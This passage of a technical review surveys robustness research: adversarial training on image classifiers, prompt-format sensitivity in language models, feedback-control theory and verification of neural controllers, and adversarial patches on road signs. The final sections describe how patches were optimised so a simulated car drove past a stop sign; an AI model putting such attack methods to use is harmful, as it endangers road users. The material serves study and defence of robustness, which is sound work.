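The existing methods fell short of this ideal because they did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this difference for TRADES and for a method that uses extra unlabelled pictures. It also improved ordinary and robust accuracy.

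However, almost any two different photographs are separated by this much, because two CIFAR-10 pictures are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that amount. The classifier in the proof is also defined using every possible picture of each class, while a real training program has only a sample. Yang and colleagues therefore refute the claim that robust and accurate classifiers cannot exist for these collections, but they do not show that anyone can learn such a classifier from the available data.

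Nakkiran takes a position between the two. As *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarises it, accuracy falls because the available models are too simple for a robust solution. This explanation fits the failures of Mądry and colleagues' small networks.

Theoretical work in 2026 has not settled whether adversarial training must reduce ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified networks that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. For classes that form bell-shaped clouds, it proves that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case with no loss. Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply to these classes because bell-shaped clouds overlap.

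Training models to be robust still lowers their accuracy, though by less than it used to. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists remedies such as TRADES, extra weight on misclassified examples and additional unlabelled data, but still describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as hard to handle. *VanillaBench* found that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary models in accuracy than early ones were, but that the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

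### Scaling and the human limit

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, data size and data quality. They used the formulas to arrive at a network with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous record.

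The same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best networks in the study used somewhat more than 10²¹ calculations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion, and a better training method could make it irrelevant.

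To understand the predicted limit, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that the team's best network got wrong. The researchers' average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the unaltered versions. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice.

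If people got every picture right that the network did, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted accuracy limit. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not people. Still, the study shows that part of the measured error at the usual limit of 8/255 comes from pictures whose original label is no longer right.

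### Models that ignore changes that matter

When a small change to a picture alters its true label, a network that keeps the original label passes a robustness test but makes a mistake. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deliberately created inputs whose true label changes while the model's answer stays the same, which they call invariance adversarial examples. In one, altering 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

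Researchers wrote a program that took an image of a digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the first image to look more like the second, within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

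The researchers tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at this limit. It gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 digits but agreed with the people on only 63% of them. It agreed with the people on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

Adversarial training had the same effect. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose label had changed, while a network trained against PGD at this limit agreed on none. Networks did worse as the perturbations in training grew, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

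Choosing a better limit on the size of input changes does not let robust training avoid this conflict, because a norm does not measure whether a change alters the meaning of an input. Suppose that the smallest change that turns a particular image of a 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while a harmless change of lighting has size 0.5. A model that is stable only up to 0.2 may fail under the new lighting, and one that is stable up to 0.5 must call the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always ranks harmless changes below meaningful ones is as hard as solving the classification task.

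Test sets can hide the fault because they contain few borderline cases. In the standard collection of digits, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8. This clue still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

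Low sensitivity is therefore not enough, and developers also need to test whether a model's output changes when the correct answer does. The digit experiments allowed changes about ten times as large as the usual limit for colour photographs, so they exaggerate the problem for current image classifiers. However, the 727 invalid pictures show that the problem already occurs in those classifiers.

### Protection against other kinds of change

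Some protection carries over from one norm to another because the perturbation sets overlap. On CIFAR-10, a model that is stable for all changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5 is also stable when every value changes by up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 brightness levels, which is less than a third of the usual maximum-norm limit of 8 levels. Conversely, stability under changes of up to 8 levels per value guarantees stability only up to a Euclidean norm of 0.031.

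Any further protection has to come from what the network happens to learn. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained only against maximum-norm changes, kept good accuracy under PGD attacks with a Euclidean norm of up to 4.5. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because PGD may have missed the harmful changes. The same network's accuracy fell sharply once the maximum-norm limit exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Tramèr and colleagues cite three studies in which robustness to one kind of small change reduced robustness to others.

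Blur, fog and changes of lighting usually alter many pixels by more than 8 levels, so they lie outside the perturbation set. For example, suppose a classifier only checks whether a picture's average brightness is above 0.5. A picture with an average of 0.55 keeps its label under any change of less than 0.05 per pixel, a margin larger than the usual limit of 8/255, but a cloud that darkens the whole scene by 0.1 changes the label. The linear model with 10,000 inputs has the opposite weakness. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction doesn't affect its score, because its positive and negative weights cancel, but a tiny computed change flips the label. Real networks can also become more robust to one kind of change and less robust to another, as Ford and colleagues' contrast tests showed.

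Natural shifts, such as a new camera or a different mix of subjects, differ even more from the training problem. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks respond to features people can see, so they may cope better with unfamiliar pictures. But a visible feature can be just as misleading as a fragile one. If every picture of a boat in the training set shows water, a robust network may learn to recognise water and fail on a boat in a car park.

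## Small changes to the text given to language models

A word cannot change by a tiny amount in the way that a pixel can change by a thousandth of its range. A language model receives its prompt, the text it is given, as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a researcher could calculate a Jacobian or a Lipschitz constant for those numbers. But most points between two tokens do not correspond to any text, so the result would mainly describe inputs that never occur.

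### Edits and meaning

The closest equivalent to a norm for text is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It doesn't separate harmless edits from harmful ones. Replacing one letter turns "The payment is now due" into "The payment is not due", which means the opposite. "You have to pay now" is much further from the first sentence but means almost the same.

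Embeddings, which represent a whole text as a list of numbers, have a similar weakness. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 279 competition problems, producing two versions of each. The original solution method still worked for one version but not for the other. They then compared embeddings to search for the original of each edited problem. The correct original ranked first nearly every time for both kinds of edit, so closeness to the original did not indicate whether its solution method still worked.

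Researchers usually limit the perturbation set to edits that preserve the text's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to find it. Typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt and rewordings can all qualify. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds, such as deleted words. The essential information survived in 99.8% of the cases.

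A faulty rewording can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report withdrawing an earlier version of their test, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A model with a consistent opinion had to answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, and the test counted this as a disagreement.

CheckList, a method described in ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, tests a model by using a program to alter many sentences and comparing the model's outputs before and after. One test swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typos, and another adds a random web address to a social-media post. The model passes both if its output stays the same. A third test, for models that rate texts as positive or negative, adds a positive phrase. The model passes if its confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount.

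### Spread, flip rate and consistent accuracy

Three measures are common when a model answers the same questions in several formats:

- The spread is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.
- The flip rate, as for images, is the share of comparisons in which the answer changes.
- Consistent accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every format.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in ten formats each:

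| Questions | Formats in which the model is right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | All ten | 550 |
| 30 | Seven | 210 |
| 10 | Four | 40 |
| 5 | None | 0 |

The model gives 800 correct answers out of 1,000, so its average accuracy is 80%, but its consistent accuracy is only 55%. The spread across formats could still be zero, because every format can have exactly 80 correct answers if the errors fall on different questions. Even then, the result for 40 questions depends on the format, and two formats picked at random produce different answers to 19% of the questions on average.

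Consistent accuracy is the text counterpart of robust accuracy for images. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, testing more formats cannot raise its consistent accuracy or narrow its spread, so studies that use different numbers of formats are hard to compare. Good results on ordinary variations also give little assurance about prompts designed to make a model fail.

### The 2023 study of prompt formats

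Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much formatting alone could affect a model's performance. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they kept the worked examples and questions fixed and varied only details such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tested ten randomly chosen formats per task on several versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, two families of open models.

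The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the effect. GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The choice of format also affected comparisons between models. When one of two versions of Llama 2 (with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters) led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. Using the same format for every model doesn't make such a comparison fair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another.

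Studies from 2024 found that rewording had similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites one with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases, in which paraphrases changed the ranking of the models. In another, a chat version of Llama 2 scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

### Errors in scoring

A test can also exaggerate sensitivity by marking correct answers wrong. A scoring program that looks for fixed wording will miss a correct answer that the model phrases differently. Many studies, including most of Sclar and colleagues' tests, instead take the listed option with the highest probability as the answer, which ignores what the model would have written. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these methods account for much of the reported sensitivity.

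Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in the usual ways and also had a language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between templates in how they ranked four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

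The results for mathematics problems support this explanation. The usual scoring program for these problems already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and measured sensitivity was about as low with this program as with the judge.

However, the researchers' own check by human markers shows that individual answers were less stable than the averages. The markers assessed 50 questions from each set, with answers from all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the rest, about a quarter, the choice of template could decide whether the answer was right. The answers were all right or all wrong for 88% of short factual questions, but for only 52% of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues describe the influence of templates as minimal, which is fair for average accuracy but not for a user who relies on a single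 answer.

### Tests of newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the six sets:

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
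| Typos, spacing errors, split or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Both commercial models handled extra characters much better than the small Llama model, but typos and similar errors still clearly reduced their performance. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. The low figures for rewording may be too favourable, because a language model wrote the new versions and may have made the questions easier to understand.

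The evidence on model size is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were more robust. In *Brittlebench*, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a smaller average loss than the 8-billion-parameter version, but the mid-sized one of three Qwen models did worst. The 11-task study also found that answers given with more confidence were more stable, much as a large margin helps protect an image classifier's label.

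Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in correctness occurs between versions of the same question. If a model gets a question right in a share p of its versions, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). In the invented example, this variance averages 0.087 over the 100 questions. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so changes of format account for 54% of it. In the study, the share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These results are upper limits on the effect of the edits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from chance variation between runs.

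### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they calculate. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most probable token, but the computer system that runs it may still introduce small differences. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes software that extracts facts about healthcare companies from web pages. In an extreme case it reports, three identical requests about one page returned 1, 39 and 2 relations.

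This variation between runs can look like sensitivity to format. Suppose a model always fails 17% of the questions and answers each of the others correctly 96% of the time, whatever the format. Its average accuracy is 80%, and it gets about 55% of the questions right in all ten formats, as in the invented example. A tester can distinguish this variation from sensitivity to format only by repeating identical prompts.

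Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for models that act as judges of other texts. They gave each item to a model four times, twice in each of two wordings, and calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical prompts

When Claude Opus 4.7 re-rated the coherence of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating to 91.6% of them with an identical prompt and 73.6% with a reworded one. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 18 percentage points.

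The test covered 25 models, including several from 2026. The average loss from rewording was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same company are not independent evidence, because they tend to share training data and methods. After allowing for this, the researchers could show an effect above their threshold of two points only for coherence and truth. Hua and colleagues' solution therefore has a limit, since a judge that replaces a rigid scoring program can itself be sensitive to how its instructions are worded.

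Subtracting agreement rates can understate the effect of rewording when a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time in one wording and 60% of the time in another. Its answers match about 51% of the time for identical prompts and 50% of the time for different wordings. The calculated effect is one point, although rewording changed the probability of "yes" by ten points. In one test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, coherence ratings matched for 63.0% of identical prompts and 62.8% of reworded ones, so the gap was tiny even though the ratings were far from stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when agreement between identical prompts is below 90%. A tester with enough computing time can instead run each wording many times and compare how often each answer occurs.

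### Finding the cause of a changed answer

Some studies change one fact in a prompt to see whether a model is biased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9% of them. This is weak evidence of gender bias, because the model also gave a different answer on 14.1% of the questions, about seven fewer, when the researchers merely reworded one sentence in each.

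The ISO/IEC draft recommends minimal pairs for comparisons of this kind, meaning two inputs that differ only in the property under study. Yang and colleagues object that a text edit can't isolate a property because it always changes the wording too. They propose comparing each targeted edit with a harmless rewording that changes about the same share of the text, using the same questions for both. Sampling answers to the unchanged prompt also helps show how much answers vary by chance.

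In data from an earlier study of medical prompts, this comparison showed a significant effect of gender or writing style in only 5 of 120 tests. In another experiment, where models identified people's occupations from short biographies, a clear gender bias remained. The comparison can therefore remove false alarms without hiding every real effect.

Yang and colleagues also found that flip rates are much less likely to detect a real effect than measures that compare the probabilities of all possible answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, so the flip rate does not change.

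### Edits that change the right answer

A low flip rate is a fault if the edits change the correct answer. Image models trained to ignore minor edits to the image can miss a small change that turns a 3 into a 5, and language models can repeat a familiar solution after an edit has made it wrong.

In one of Huang and colleagues' problems, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of 720 arrangements meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts, so a single run would have been a poor test of whether it could.

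All 18 models in the study did worse when an edit made the original method useless. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems and 95.0% of those with harmless edits, but only 78.5% of those that needed a new method. Its score dropped partly because the new problems were harder. After inspecting 20 errors, the researchers estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors came from applying remembered solutions where they did not fit. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimate was 25%.

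Later studies used puzzles that models are likely to have seen many times in training. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered ones, often because they repeated the familiar solution.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The altered version changes three letters so that he leaves on Monday, and the ordinary meaning of the words is enough to answer it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering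 80.5% of them correctly and 50.5% of the real ones.

The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, which suggests that memorization caused many of the errors. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results may overstate the problem for models that work through a question before answering. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less accuracy than the others.

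Whether a small edit changes a language model's answer can depend on the kind of edit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) includes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems that had either been reworded or had a number changed. The model's answer often stayed the same for more than 95% of the reworded problems, but typically for fewer than 10% of the problems with a changed number.

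## When a model works inside a feedback loop

A model that steers a vehicle partly determines what the vehicle's camera records next, so the model is part of a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the reading with a target, and the controller's action changes the quantity the sensor measures next.

Cruise control is a simple example of feedback. Suppose a long hill would slow a car by 10 km/h if the throttle stayed where it was. The controller needs no information about the hill. It opens the throttle enough to add 4 km/h for every 1 km/h that the speedometer reads below the target. The car settles 2 km/h below the target, because at that speed the controller adds 8 km/h, which offsets all but 2 km/h of the slowdown.

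The same controller also passes on sensor errors. If the speedometer reads 5 km/h too high on a level road, the car ends up 4 km/h too slow. Åström's control engineering lecture *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) lists this as one of two drawbacks of feedback. The other is that feedback can make a system unstable, so that deviations grow instead of shrinking.

### The sensitivity function

In the cruise control, the loop gain is 4. In most systems the gain depends on how quickly a disturbance varies, because engines and sensors respond with a delay. Engineers therefore describe the loop by its transfer function, L, which gives a complex number for each frequency. This number combines the gain and the delay of everything in the loop. The sensitivity function is

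S = 1/(1 + L)

The size of S at a given frequency is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. For the long hill, S = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The fraction of a sensor error that reaches the car's speed is L/(1 + L) = 0.8. S and L/(1 + L) always add to 1, so no controller can suppress both disturbances and sensor errors at the same frequency.

At higher frequencies, a correction may arrive half a cycle late and push in the same direction as the disturbance. If L = −0.5, then S = 2, and feedback doubles the disturbance. If L = −1, the loop can oscillate without any disturbance.

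The peak of S over all frequencies measures how close L comes to −1. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains that a large peak means the system is close to instability. According to Åström's formulas, a loop with a peak of 2 stays stable if its gain rises by any factor below 2, or if its corrections are delayed by less than about 29 degrees, roughly a twelfth of a cycle. A peak of 1.4 raises these margins to a factor of 3.5 and about 42 degrees.

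Some processes limit how low the peak can be. The dynamics of the X-29, an experimental aircraft, ruled out a peak below 1.6, and a peak of 1.6 guarantees a delay margin of only 36 degrees. The aircraft's engineers had specified 45 degrees and could not reach it, despite great expense.

Delay sets a similar limit for unstable processes, such as an upright stick that topples when left alone. If the deviation grows as e^(pt) and the loop has a delay of τ, the peak is at least e^(pτ). For a stick half a metre long, p is about 4.4 per second. The peak is then at least 1.09 if the camera and network take 0.02 seconds, and at least 2.4 if a larger network takes 0.2 seconds. The larger network could therefore make the loop less robust even if it has better robust accuracy on single pictures.

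S describes the whole loop, including the process under control, while input sensitivity describes only the model. Making the model more sensitive can therefore lower S. A cruise control that ignores the speedometer has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the hill then slows the car by the full 10 km/h. Raising the loop gain from 4 to 9 makes the controller more than twice as sensitive and reduces the shortfall to 1 km/h. S applies only to linear systems, but engineers can use it with a neural network for small deviations around one operating point, taking the network's Jacobian as its gain.

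### The Bode integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode found that a loop cannot reduce disturbances at every frequency if it meets certain conditions. Chen, in *2 principles of feedback design*, gives them for a linear loop with one input and one output. L and S must be stable ratios of polynomials, and L must shrink at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, where ω is the frequency. Then

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

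The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another.

Suppose a controller halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second. If the amplification is spread evenly between 10 and 20 radians per second, disturbances in that band double. If the loop can amplify only in a band half as wide, disturbances in the narrower band quadruple. An unstable process increases the amplification further, because the integral then equals π times the sum of the process's growth rates instead of zero. With a single growth rate of 2 per second, disturbances between 10 and 20 radians per second would grow by a factor of about 3.7 instead of 2.

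The conditions matter, as the loop L = 1/s shows, where s is the imaginary unit times the frequency ω. Here L shrinks only as 1/ω and S never exceeds 1, so the loop amplifies no disturbance. Chen notes that L usually shrinks as 1/ω or faster in practical mechanical systems.

The loss of ordinary accuracy in adversarial training only loosely resembles the waterbed effect. The integral fixes a total for every loop that meets its conditions, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies increases it at others. Ordinary and robust accuracy are different measures, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved that both can be perfect if the classes are far enough apart. Åström derives the waterbed effect from the dynamics of linear loops and draws no parallel with machine learning.

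### The small-gain theorem

Engineers never know a process exactly, since parts wear and loads vary. The small-gain theorem gives how much modelling error a feedback loop can tolerate. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a workshop course, states it for a loop with a known part, M, and an unknown part, Δ. Both are linear, do not change over time and are stable on their own. The gain of each part is the largest factor by which it amplifies any sine wave. The loop is stable for every Δ with gain below a given number m exactly when the gain of M is at most 1/m.

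The proof has two parts. If M meets the limit, a wave of any frequency returns weaker after each trip around the loop, so L cannot reach or circle the point −1. If M exceeds the limit at some frequency, an engineer can construct an allowed Δ, for instance from a gain and a delay, that makes L exactly −1 at that frequency. This Δ is analogous to an adversarial example, and the engineer can study its effects in a detailed simulation.

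In one of NASA's examples, the model of the process is assumed to be accurate to within 10% for slow changes and less accurate for fast ones. With a slow controller, the loop tolerates errors 3.3 times as large as assumed. With a controller five times as fast, an error only 70% of the assumed size makes the loop oscillate, even though the loop's phase margin (its tolerance for added delay) looks ample at 76 degrees.

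For nonlinear components such as neural networks, Lipschitz constants can replace gains. If the product of these constants around the loop is below 1, bounded errors are still guaranteed to have bounded effects, but a product above 1 no longer proves that the loop can fail.

### A loop with one state

The following loop is small enough to check by hand:

next state = 0.5 × state + 0.2 × f(state + sensor error)

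The function f is the controller, and the sensor error is never larger than ε. To find the effect of the errors, compare a run with a perfect sensor and a run with errors from the same starting state. Let d be the size of the gap between the two states. If f has a Lipschitz constant of K, then

next gap ≤ 0.5d + 0.2K(d + ε)

For K = 2, the right-hand side is 0.9d + 0.4ε. Starting from zero, the gap is at most 0.4ε after one step, 0.76ε after two and 1.084ε after three. It can never exceed 4ε, because 0.9 × 4ε + 0.4ε = 4ε. The effect of an isolated error shrinks by at least 10% per step. The loop therefore meets both of Rungger and Tabuada's aims, bounded effects and recovery.

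For K = 3, the right-hand side is 1.1d + 0.6ε. This limit grows at every step, so the argument gives no fixed bound. The threshold is K = 2.5. The small-gain argument gives the same value, because the rest of the loop multiplies a lasting change in f's output by 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

Whether a loop with K = 3 fails depends on whether f amplifies or opposes deviations. If f(x) = 3x, deviations grow by 10% per step. If f(x) = −3x, the next state is −0.1 times the state minus 0.6 times the sensor error, so the gap never exceeds 0.67ε. A single disturbance then shrinks to a tenth of its size in one step, compared with half if the controller does nothing. The Lipschitz constant ignores the sign of the response, so it is 3 in both cases. A training penalty on sensitivity could therefore weaken a useful correction as well as a harmful reaction.

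### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis takes the direction of the controller's response into account by calculating which states the loop can reach:

1. Choose a set of starting states.
2. Enclose all the commands that the network could give for those states, as a verifier does for a single network.
3. Enclose all the states that the process could reach under those commands before the next command.
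4. Check these states against the requirement, and use them as the starting set for the next round.

Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next. In the loop with f(x) = −3x and no sensor error, a state that starts between −1 and 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1 after one step. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1 because it treats 0.5x and −0.6x, which add up to the next state, as unrelated. After 50 steps, the calculated range is −117 to 117, although the true range has shrunk almost to zero. Practical tools limit this growth by tracking shared inputs, and they often divide the starting set into smaller pieces.

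Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly comparison of such tools. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 tasks in which a neural network controls a simulated process. The results below show the range of difficulty:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
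| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction |
| Keep a simple aeroplane model within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | CORA proved it after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each direction |
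| Dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit | No tool settled it; JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |

The networks have at most a thousand units and 12 inputs, so they are much smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle outside a feedback loop. In the pole task, the network gives 500 commands in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the overestimates build up over so many rounds. Simulations of the spacecraft looked fine, but the range CORA calculated grew enormously. The organisers reused the tasks from 2025, and the list of solved problems hardly changed.

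Several verification results depended on parts of the loop outside the network. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of four starting climb rates when the simulated pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, they proved safety for only one. For a single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, and under this assumption the same controller failed the requirement.

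Robust training also made controllers easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller.

All these controllers receive numbers such as position and speed, and the proofs assume that the equations of motion are right. When a system reads signs through a camera, nobody can write an equation for every picture the camera might take, so researchers test the whole system instead.

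### Stop signs in a driving simulator

Researchers have often measured attacks on road-sign detectors by the share of video frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether these misses would make a car drive past a stop sign. They printed signs with adversarial patches from three published attack methods and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They then ran four detectors on the videos to measure how often each recognised the sign at each distance.

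A driving simulator supplied the rest of the system, including a tracker, a route planner and controls for the brakes and steering. In each frame, the researchers randomly deleted the sign at the rate they had measured for that distance. They tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs for each combination of speed, detector and attack.

The detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over distance. Yet wherever the car stopped reliably for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the altered ones in every run. The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect, because the same detector missed the ordinary sign in 66% of frames. It could not detect either sign from far away.

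The tracker was the main reason the car still stopped. A tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly misses it. In Baidu's driving software, Apollo, the tracker is set to start tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drop it after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses the sign in a given run of six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance is about 89%.

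The distance at which the detector misses a sign also matters. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. In one case the detector still recognised the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign in memory when the car had to brake. Misses at closer range then made no difference.

Wang and colleagues designed stronger attacks by optimising the patches for the distances at which a miss can still prevent braking, and by giving each apparent size of the sign the weight it has during a real approach. Against one detector, YOLO v5, the average miss rate rose from 41% to 62%. At 35 miles per hour, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from 0% to 100%. A moderate increase in model error was enough because the extra misses came at distances that mattered for braking.

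The original result of no violations also depended on the settings. With gentler braking, the older attack on YOLO v5 made the car pass the line in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% using another driving program's. In a separate test with a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt, even the original attack caused collisions in 47% of runs on average.

The simulation may also have made the tracker look too effective. It deleted detections independently, but neighbouring frames of a real video are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. A real detector with the same miss rate could therefore miss many frames in a row more often.

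### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The same research group later tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that were on sale in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, NDSS security conference 2025). Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs. The researchers did not know how the cars' software worked, so they used three attack methods to compute patches on two public detectors.

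The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector. They drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks on other models in the original papers.

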